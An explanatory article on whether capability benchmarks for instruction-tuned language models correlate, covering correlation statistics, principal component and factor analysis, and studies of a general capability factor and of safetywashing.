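# How capability benchmarks for instruction-tuned language models correlate, and whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct

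## Benchmark scores, instruction-tuned models and the statistics that compare them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, for comparing AI systems. Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on dozens of benchmarks. Capability benchmarks cover areas such as school mathematics, medical examinations, logic puzzles and common sense, and researchers treat the scores as evidence of what a model can do. Safety benchmarks are those that their authors or users present as measuring safety, for instance whether a model resists misuse, treats groups of people fairly or answers truthfully.

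Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, put the mean correlation among instruction-tuned models at 67.5%. Where safety scores also simply follow capability, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice that Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

### What a score is, and what takes the test

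BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used capability benchmark, contains 23 kinds of problem and 6,511 questions. In one kind, the model must decide whether a logical formula is true or false, and in another it must choose from eleven options the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Blind guessing scores about 50% on the formulas and 9% on the shapes, so the same raw score can mean different things. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a public leaderboard whose software takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so no model leaves a question blank.

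Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. Scores are usually calculated by averaging right and wrong answers. This relies on a simple theory from educational testing, in which the observed score equals a true score plus random error. The theory assumes that the error averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Language models fit these assumptions poorly because changes in wording, settings or surrounding text can shift their performance systematically. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so shifts caused by wording cannot average out.

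Language models come in two forms, base and instruction-tuned. Developers make a base model by training a network on a very large body of text to predict the next word. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers make an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, by training a base model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and commonly on human or automated judgements of which of two responses is better. Much of the behaviour that interests safety researchers, such as declining a dangerous request, depends heavily on this further training, and two models built on the same base can differ in that behaviour while containing much the same knowledge.

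The statistics come mostly from psychology, especially intelligence testing, where many people take many tests and researchers look for patterns across them. Here models take the place of people, and the set of models in a study is its panel. Kearns gives three reasons to be careful with this substitution. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, so a panel is not a fair sample. The population of models also changes fast. And unlike people, models have design parameters, above all their size, that strongly influence performance on most tasks and that outsiders can often look up.

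### Correlation across a panel

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores vary together, on a scale from −1 to +1. The example here uses five invented models, two capability benchmarks and a safety test on which a higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 (1st) | 95 (1st) | 70 (3rd) |
| Q | 80 (2nd) | 60 (3rd) | 50 (5th) |
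| R | 70 (3rd) | 65 (2nd) | 90 (1st) |
| S | 60 (4th) | 50 (4th) | 60 (4th) |
| T | 50 (5th) | 30 (5th) | 80 (2nd) |

The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. Each model's difference from the average on A is multiplied by its difference from the average on B, and the products add up to 1,400. Dividing that sum by 1,500, which reflects how widely the scores on each benchmark spread, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.93. The correlation would reach 1 only if the five points lay on a straight line.

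The Spearman correlation, written rho, uses only the rankings. With no ties, the formula is rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A and B give every model the same rank except Q and R, which each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Between A and the safety test, the rank differences are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, so the squares add up to 26 and rho is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. In this panel, the more capable models tend weakly to be less safe. Many papers write these coefficients as percentages, so a correlation of 67.5% means a coefficient of 0.675, not that two tests share 67.5% of their content.

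Spearman correlation suits benchmark scores because it does not assume a linear relationship. It uses only the models' rankings, which are unaffected if a ten-point gain is easy in the middle of a benchmark and very hard near the top. It is also less sensitive than Pearson correlation to a single extreme case. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* simulates 100 pairs of unrelated values and adds one outlying pair. As that pair moves further away, the Pearson correlation rises while the Spearman correlation stays the same, though several outliers together inflate both.

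Ranks offer less protection against outliers in a small panel. Adding to the table a sixth, much weaker model that scores 20 on both A and the safety test raises the Pearson correlation between the two tests from −0.3 to 0.58, and rho from −0.3 to 0.26. The sign of both coefficients therefore depends on whether the researcher includes that one model.

### From many benchmarks to one capabilities score

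Researchers often reduce each model's capability scores to a single number before comparing them with a safety test, because comparing the test with every benchmark separately would produce a long list of correlation coefficients. They start with a matrix that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with tightly bunched scores.

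Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. For A and B with the original five models, the two standardised benchmarks get equal weight, and the first component accounts for about 97% of the variance across models in the matrix. The remaining 3% comes from differences between each model's standardised scores on A and B.

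The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends directly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If b benchmarks all have the same positive Pearson correlation r with one another, the share is (1 + (b − 1)r) / b, so twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.675 would give 70%. Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks and found a share of 70.8% for instruction-tuned models and 78.3% for base models. Real correlations are not all equal, so the formula applies only approximately, but it suggests that a large first component and a high average correlation are nearly the same finding and should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

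A model's capabilities score is its position on the first component. In Ren and colleagues' panel, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large open model, scored 4.85 and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Zero is the panel's average, so the scores have no meaning outside the panel. A safety benchmark's capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on that benchmark. Ren and colleagues first converted every safety measure so that higher meant safer, for example by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones.

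### Measurement error and single questions

Principal component analysis does not separate out error. If a benchmark's odd answer format lowers some models' scores, the resulting differences go into the components. Factor analysis instead assumes that each observed score has a part that comes from shared factors and a part specific to the benchmark, which Kearns writes as x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of latent factors, which are unobserved quantities assumed to affect several benchmarks. L contains the loadings, which express how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. Principal component analysis is roughly the same equation with e set to zero.

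The difference matters most for prediction. Kearns expects components to overfit the benchmarks in the matrix, and so to generalize less well to new ones. A weakness of factor analysis is that the researcher must decide what the factors are. In exploratory factor analysis, the data determine all the loadings and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which benchmarks should load on which factor, then checks the fit. Neither procedure can establish by itself that a factor is a real ability, because a factor that tracks model size would look much the same.

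Item response theory estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the chance of a right answer as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. Another parameter, discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models, and a floor can allow for guessing. On a question with five options the floor is 20%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the floor and 100%. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same overall accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they failed different questions.

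### Do two names stand for two things?

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a new test measures anything new, and they check for two kinds of validity. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same property agree with one another, while discriminant validity requires that tests of different properties agree less. Kearns illustrates both with mathematics. A model that scores above average on one mathematics benchmark should do so on another. But if mathematics scores tracked scores on geography trivia just as closely, there would be little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability rather than general performance on benchmarks.

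By the same reasoning, if safety is one distinct property, safety benchmarks should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with capability benchmarks. A low correlation with capability is not enough on its own, because a benchmark whose scores were mostly random noise would also show one.

Comparing safety and capability benchmarks risks the jangle fallacy, which is treating two measures as distinct because they have different names. It also risks the opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, which is treating two measures as identical because they share a name, since fairness, honesty and resistance to attack all count as "safety". Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, grades the evidence for either fallacy as weak, moderate or strong. He also simulated two measures that correlate with each other at 0.40 and with an outside criterion at 0.10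 and 0.20. A sample of 500 participants was too small to detect the difference between those last two correlations reliably, but 950 was enough. Ren and colleagues had 26 instruction-tuned models. That many can reveal large contrasts between benchmarks, but small differences between two coefficients deserve little weight.

### Capability and propensity

Some safety scores may behave differently from capability scores because they reflect a model's propensities (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce worse ones because it favours people of a certain age or gender. Improving its scheduling skill would not obviously remove that bias.

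Some safety benchmarks measure knowledge and others measure tendencies. Among those that Ren and colleagues examined, ETHICS tests how well a model understands human ethical norms, which is largely a matter of knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats back the answer the user prefers. Ren and colleagues warn that intuitive predictions about which scores rise with capability are often wrong and that only measurement can settle them. The natural prediction here, that the ETHICS score rises with capability and the sycophancy score need not, therefore has to be tested.

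Propensities also complicate the statistics. In the standard statistical models, more capability never hurts performance, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A language model that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance, one that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and only a model within a certain band of risk aversion chooses well. The researchers therefore replace the standard S-shaped curve with one that is high inside the band and falls on both sides. They also wrote easy test questions so that a wrong answer would indicate a propensity rather than a lack of ability.

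Spearman correlation measures how consistently one variable rises or falls as another increases, so it can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. If models at both ends of the risk-aversion scale choose badly and those in the middle choose well, rho between risk aversion and success may be close to zero, even though risk aversion determines the outcome in every case.

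## How strongly capability benchmarks correlate, and how much the correlations vary

The mean correlation of 67.5% comes from 26 instruction-tuned models that anyone could download in 2024. Eight are from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 series and five from Meta's Llama series. The rest are three Mistral models, three Falcon models, two each from the Gemma, Yi and DeepSeek series, and Databricks' DBRX. The 26 models range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, nearly all of them untuned counterparts of these models. Neither set included the commercial models of the time, such as those behind ChatGPT.

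### Twelve benchmarks and one score

Across the 66 pairs of the twelve capability benchmarks, the correlations for chat models had a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If they followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would lie between 53% and 82%. Ren and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with the capabilities score, which they built separately for base and chat models. The figures are Spearman correlations in percent.

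| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical examination questions | 94.7 | 89.7 | −5.0 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 89.6 | 88.9 | −0.7 |
| Winogrande | Working out what an ambiguous word refers to | 92.1 | 88.7 | −3.4 |
| COPA | Everyday cause and effect | 81.4 | 87.8 | +6.4 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning about a passage | 86.0 | 86.1 | +0.1 |
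| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 93.7 | 84.9 | −8.8 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 95.5 | 83.8 | −11.7 |
| MMLU | Questions from 57 academic and professional subjects | 93.1 | 83.2 | −9.9 |
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems in mathematics | 86.6 | 80.7 | −5.9 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a word from a long passage | 72.8 | 80.4 | +7.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 kinds of difficult puzzle | 81.4 | 80.2 | −1.2 |
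| MATH | Competition mathematics | 84.4 | 61.5 | −22.9 |

In chat models, eleven of the twelve benchmarks correlate with the score at more than 80%. These figures exceed the 67.5% between pairs because the score averages over twelve benchmarks, which cancels much of the error in any one of them, and because each benchmark is part of the score. If all 66 pairs correlated at 67.5%, each benchmark would correlate with the score at 84%. A thirteenth benchmark that was just as closely related to the other twelve but, like the safety benchmarks, was not part of the score would correlate with it at 81%.

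MATH's correlation with the score differed most between base and chat models. It was about as strong as the other benchmarks' correlations in base models, but by far the weakest in chat models. Ren and colleagues suggest that MATH and LAMBADA, which correlate less with the other tasks, may measure more distinct capabilities. MATH's weak correlation in chat models might also come from how answers are marked. The model writes out its answer, and software checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one, so a chat model may lose marks for a correct answer in an unexpected form.

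The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Five of the twelve (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA and LAMBADA) test everyday inference or word prediction. Two test mathematics, and none requires the model to write software. The first principal component also gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the rest, so MATH counts roughly two thirds as much as MedQA in the chat models' scores.

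### Do the figures fit together?

Ren and colleagues found that the first principal component explains 70.8% of the variance, slightly more than the 70.2% it would explain for twelve benchmarks that all correlated at 0.675. A slight excess is expected because, for a given mean correlation, the first component explains the least variance when all the correlations are equal.

The table's correlations also provide a check on the reported shares of variance. When principal component analysis uses standardised scores, the share of variance that a component explains equals the average squared correlation between the benchmarks and that component. Averaging the squared correlations gives 69.4% for the chat column, against the reported 70.8%, and 77.2% for the base column, against 78.3%. Small gaps are expected because the table's correlations are based on ranks.

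Among base models, the first principal component explains 78.3% of the variance in capability scores. Assuming all pairs of benchmarks are equally correlated, this implies an average correlation of roughly 0.76, about 0.08 higher than among chat models.

### How much of the spread is noise

The standard deviation of 14.3 points may partly reflect chance rather than real differences in how closely pairs of benchmarks are related. With a panel of 26 models, the measured correlations would vary somewhat even if every pair had the same true correlation. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this chance variation, but Ren and colleagues don't report one.

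The sampling error of a single correlation is approximately (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), where r is the correlation and n is the number of models. For r = 0.675 and n = 26, the error is 0.11, or about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.39 to 0.84, and slightly wider after correcting for the use of ranks. Two pairs of benchmarks with measured correlations of 55% and 80% could therefore have the same true correlation.

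Because variances add, we can subtract the variance due to chance (10.9², or about 119) from the observed variance (14.3², or about 204). If the errors of the 66 coefficients were independent, chance would account for more than half of the observed variance, and the true correlations would have a standard deviation of about 9 points instead of 14.

However, the errors in the 66 coefficients are not independent, because all the coefficients come from the same 26 models and each benchmark appears in 11 pairs. One unusual model can therefore raise or lower many coefficients together. Such shared errors shift the mean more than they widen the spread, so chance probably explains less of the 14.3 points than the simple subtraction suggests, and the mean of 67.5% is less certain than an average of 66 numbers would normally be. The eight Qwen models have much in common, which further reduces the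 amount of independent information.

The same caution applies to the fall in MATH from 84.4% to 61.5%. If the base and chat panels were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance.

### A later and wider panel

The research organisation Epoch AI has published correlations for newer benchmarks and models. The page is undated, but the data include Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. The researchers compared 15 benchmarks (17 according to one passage), which they sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, and 0.73 overall. One sentence on the page swaps the first two figures, but Epoch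 AI's newsletter confirms that 0.79 is the same-category median.

Benchmarks with the same label correlate more strongly than benchmarks with different labels, as convergent and discriminant validity require, but the difference is only 0.11. A model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

The cross-category median is very close to the 67.5% of 2024, although the two analyses have little in common. Ren and colleagues ran the same tests on one set of models of similar age. Epoch AI uses results from its benchmarking database, where many models have taken only some of the tests, and it requires at least five shared models per pair of benchmarks. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orderings agree that closely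 with any given one. Pairs with more shared models give steadier figures.

The range of models affects a correlation as much as their number does. The database's entries for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation. Fiction.liveBench's entries cover only models released since December 2024, and the order of models released so close together can easily differ between tests. Epoch AI names METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as benchmarks whose high correlations hide differences between current models. The median correlation of 0.68 is therefore more useful for comparing old models with new ones than for choosing among this year's best.

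Epoch AI uses the general agreement among benchmarks to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places all models on a single scale. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, but high correlations are expected, as with the 2024 capabilities score, because each benchmark is an input to the index. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index. Factor analysis can test whether a single scale is enough.

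### Pairs that agree closely, weakly or not at all

An average correlation of about 0.7 can include some pairs of benchmarks that agree almost perfectly and others that don't agree at all. Later studies found both, and the weak correlations don't all have the same cause.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict groups' responses to surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The model receives a question and a description of the group, and estimates what share chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction that all options are equally popular scores about 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

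Across eight of the models, the score for predicting other people's answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.79 with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as word limits, and 0.71 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It was lowest, at 0.48, with OTIS AIME, a test of advanced mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving.

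Eight models are too few to establish that ranking of benchmarks. The approximate 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.99 for the correlation with MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for the correlation with the mathematics test. This is good evidence of a link with general knowledge, but only weak evidence that mathematics is less closely related. The low correlation of MATH among the 2024 chat models also suggests a weaker link for mathematics.

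A poor scoring method can also make a benchmark look distinct. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tested 26 instruction-tuned models on seven tasks in Estonian, including school examinations, trivia and grammar correction. No Pearson correlation between tasks was negative, and the highest, 0.98, was between putting phrases into the right grammatical case and finding the word that fits a definition. Summarizing radio news correlated most weakly with the other tasks.

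The scoring software used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a summary written by a person. Of the 26 models, 24 scored between 0.10 and 0.16. GPT-5 scored 0.114, slightly below Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, at 0.119. On the examination questions, GPT-5 scored 0.875 and Llama 0.542. Lillepalu and Alumäe suspect that ROUGE-L does not reliably reflect the quality of a summary. They also asked people to compare 12 models' answers to open questions. These human ratings correlated at 0.86 with the examination scores but only 0.44 with the summarisation scores. The low correlations may therefore come from the scoring rather than from a separate ability to summarise, though this evidence is indirect because people did not rate the summaries.

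The Estonian results include a clearer case of one skill improving much more than another. The EstLLM project trained Llama-3.1 8B further on Estonian data. The resulting model put 81% of phrases into the correct grammatical case, compared with 10% for the standard instruction-tuned version, but its score on the examinations was only slightly higher, at 58% compared with 54%. If many models in a panel had received such specialised training, the correlation between the two tasks would have been lower.

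*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports negative correlations between some tasks in a comparison of nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multi-turn conversations. One of its benchmarks, LoCoMo, tests memory of dialogues that average more than 600 turns, and another, MathChat, consists of short conversations about mathematics. A MathChat error-analysis task had Spearman correlations as low as −0.80 with LoCoMo tasks. Long coding dialogues, in which the model must remember earlier instructions, correlated at −0.78 with a general reasoning task from a third benchmark, MT-Bench-101. Two tasks within MT-Bench-101 correlated with each other at −0.54.

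In the overall scores, too, GLM-5 came first of nine models on LoCoMo but eighth on MathChat, while GPT-5.4 came first on MathChat but seventh on LoCoMo. Across all nine models, the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks' published scores is −0.23. For the same models, the correlation between MathChat and Multi-IF, a test of instruction following, is an ordinary 0.77.

The most negative correlations may not reflect trade-offs between abilities. With nine models, two unrelated tasks produce a correlation of −0.78 or lower about 1% of the time, and the study compares well over a hundred pairs of tasks. The models' scores are also close together on the benchmarks concerned, so small errors can reorder the models. *UniDial-EvalKit* measures how well each benchmark separates the models and treats values below 0.2 as minimal separation. LoCoMo scores 0.12, MathChat 0.08 and MT-Bench-101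 0.03.

The limit on answer length may also have affected the correlations. The researchers capped most answers at 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which could cut off models that reason at length before answering. On Multi-IF, four of the five models run in this reasoning mode scored below 35%, while the other five models all scored above 65%. The cap could make scores on some tasks correlate negatively only because the tasks require different numbers of tokens.

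The same caution applies to the highest correlations in the study. A task on sudden changes of topic correlated at more than 0.93 with several parts of SafeDialBench, a safety benchmark. *UniDial-EvalKit* attributes this to a shared ability to keep track of context, but nine models are too few to distinguish that explanation from general capability or chance.

### Shared skills and single questions

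Some agreement between benchmarks arises because their questions require the same skills. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, IFEval and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. They grouped the descriptions into 100 skills, such as solving quadratic equations or keeping to a word count. Three annotators checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them.

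Of the 100 skills, 70 occur in more than one benchmark. MATH and IFEval together cover 87, and GPQA brings the total to 98. BIG-Bench Hard adds only one more, although it contributes 5,761 questions, well over half of the set. These counts can overstate the overlap, because a benchmark covers a skill if even one of its questions tests it, and benchmarks that cover the same skills can still differ in difficulty. Even so, different benchmarks often draw on the same skills, and that alone would make their scores correlate.

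Models with similar total scores can succeed on different questions. Arda and colleagues set aside 1,905 questions and compared the strongest model's answers with those of much smaller models. The strongest model failed about 732 of the questions. On 723 of those, or 38% of the full set, at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters was right. Because the study includes 3,811 models, lucky guesses rather than hidden strengths probably explain many of these cases, especially on multiple-choice questions.

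### What instruction tuning changes

A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so instruction tuning can change it only by changing the order of the models. Some models did change places in the 2024 panels. Qwen-1.5 110B had the second-highest capabilities score among the 27 base models, but its chat version ranked seventh of 26. Qwen-1.5 72B ranked above Llama-3 8B among the base models but below it among the chat models. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference in correlation patterns between the two panels to the chat models' further training.

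Arda and colleagues made a more direct comparison than two separate panels allow by pairing 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A neural network estimated each model's mastery of each of the 100 skills from its right and wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the tuned versions' estimated mastery was more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills, more than 0.01 lower on 36, and within 0.01 of the base models' on the other 26.

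Most of these differences could be due to chance. After a correction for testing 100 skills at once, only 14 were statistically significant. The tuned models were better on 11 of these skills, mostly instruction-following ones, and worse on three, by at most 0.06. On the skills that belong mainly to IFEval, they were better by an average of 0.126, the largest gain for any benchmark. IFEval also has the most unique skills, with 13 that occur in none of the other four benchmarks. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have the strongest effect on skills that the other capability benchmarks hardly measure. Arda and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational and does not isolate the effect of tuning.

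Small average changes are compatible with the lower agreement among chat models. If tuning improves a skill in half of the models and harms it in the other half, the average change is close to zero, but the models' ranks can change a lot. Model size is one source of these uneven effects. When Hu and colleagues tested how well models predict human answers, tuned models above about 10 billion parameters consistently beat their base versions, but among smaller models the base versions tended to do better.

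The effect of tuning also depends on how much people agree on the answer. Across 13 matched pairs, Hu and colleagues found that tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the base models. The proposed explanation is that tuning teaches a model to commit to one good answer, which helps when people agree but hurts when they are divided. In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, the direct benefit was 6.46 points and the loss from narrower predictions was 1.74 points.

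The researchers read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to each option, but asked tuned models to write out percentages because that method gave better results for tuned models. Some of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore come from the difference in method.

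## Whether one general factor explains the scores

Correlations of about 0.7 between quite different benchmarks could come from one ability that affects every score, or from several abilities that tend to improve together. The psychologist Charles Spearman faced the same question in 1904, when he noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single cause, *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in tests of people. It often explains more in language models, as with the 70.8% among the chat models of 2024.

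### The first factor studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one. They analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of evaluations. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023, and only eight were instruction-tuned. The average Pearson correlation between tasks was 0.56.

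The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances a model's fit against its simplicity. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis that allowed the factors to correlate. The comprehension factor explained 33% of the variance and covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage and summarising news. Language modelling, the prediction of the next word in ordinary text, explained 31%. Reasoning explained 17% and covered mathematics and abstract patterns. BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also loaded strongly on reasoning, although many researchers count them as safety benchmarks.

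Instruction tuning correlated positively with the reasoning factor (0.44) and negatively with the language modelling factor (−0.50). A single factor could not represent both results, because tuned models would have to score both higher and lower on it. The factors were still related, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 and its root mean square error of approximation was 0.26, where researchers usually want at least 0.90 and less than 0.08 respectively. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found nearly the same three groups of tasks. However, two models disproportionately influenced the reasoning factor. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Burnell and colleagues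 note that these were the largest instruction-tuned models in the panel, so the factor may partly describe whatever distinguished those two from the others.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in a much larger panel of 591 models tested on 12 benchmarks. They started from a theory of human intelligence that separates abilities such as solving new problems, mathematical knowledge, and reading and writing. As Kearns reports, they instead found that a two-factor model fitted acceptably. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance. These two figures are nearly equivalent, since 0.81 squared is about 0.656.

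Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor would justify giving each model one overall score. They interpret the factor they found as achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge, with little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

### How parallel analysis counts factors

Principal component analysis normally produces as many components as there are benchmarks, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it explains. Each standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for five benchmarks add up to 5. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. In a small panel this rule keeps too many components, because unrelated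 benchmarks correlate by chance and this pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues become by chance alone. Krakauer carries it out as follows:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real scores.
2. Shuffle each benchmark's column of scores separately. The benchmark keeps the same average and spread, but loses any relationship with the other benchmarks.
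3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled scores.
4. Repeat the shuffling 10,000 times. Find the value that the largest eigenvalue exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles, then do the same for the second largest, and so on.
5. Keep a component only if its real eigenvalue is above the corresponding threshold.

For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, above the threshold of 2.06, so Krakauer kept the first component. The second eigenvalue was 0.35, well below its threshold of 1.48. In an analysis of nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. That was high enough to keep the component under the Kaiser criterion, which requires an eigenvalue above 1, but it was below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.92.

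Krakauer ran seven of these analyses and never kept a second component. This is weaker evidence for a single factor than it appears, because a second component could not have passed in six of the seven. When the first of five eigenvalues is 4.50, the other four share the remaining 0.50, so none of them can reach the cutoff of 1.48, even if a second ability exists. Only the analysis with six benchmarks left enough variance for a second component to pass.

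Larger panels often contain a second factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) scored 83 models on eight Danish tasks, including answering citizenship test questions, summarising news and judging the sentiment of tweets. One principal component explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept one factor. The researchers then analysed four existing sets of scores, two from the Scandinavian benchmark ScandEval and two from English-language leaderboards, and parallel analysis kept two factors in each.

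The largest of these sets, the Open LLM Leaderboard, had 2,859 models and six benchmarks. Its second factor explained only 3% of the variance. With so many models, chance correlations are tiny, so even a minor factor can pass parallel analysis. The test can help separate a factor from noise, but it does not show that the factor matters much, and it can miss an important factor in a small set.

### Studies of newer models and tests

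*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models. The benchmarks include graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, and tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond. This is better evidence for a single factor than Krakauer's small panels provide, because the factor left about 2.5 of the ten units of variance unexplained, probably enough for parallel analysis to keep a sizeable second factor if there were one.

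Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests. It uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and the second was borderline significant under parallel analysis.

That second component gives positive weight to agentic tests, which involve many-step tasks such as office work or operating a desktop computer. It gives negative weight to two visual tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all from Anthropic's Claude series and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Of the benchmarks with the largest weights on it, only FrontierMath is also among the twelve with the largest weights on the first component.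 The general component therefore represents computer use and vision less well than science, mathematics and programming.

Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from the five most similar models. These estimates tend to follow the existing pattern, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2026, scores each model on four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can put both groups in the right order.

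The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs agreed on the axes only after the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at every skill, and that a new release usually improves on the previous model in its series. The fourth axis may partly reflect a model's age, because the tests that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

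### Has the general factor weakened?

To examine whether the general factor changes over time, Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the possible scores exist, so his main analyses use only four or five benchmarks. On five (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval), the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models.

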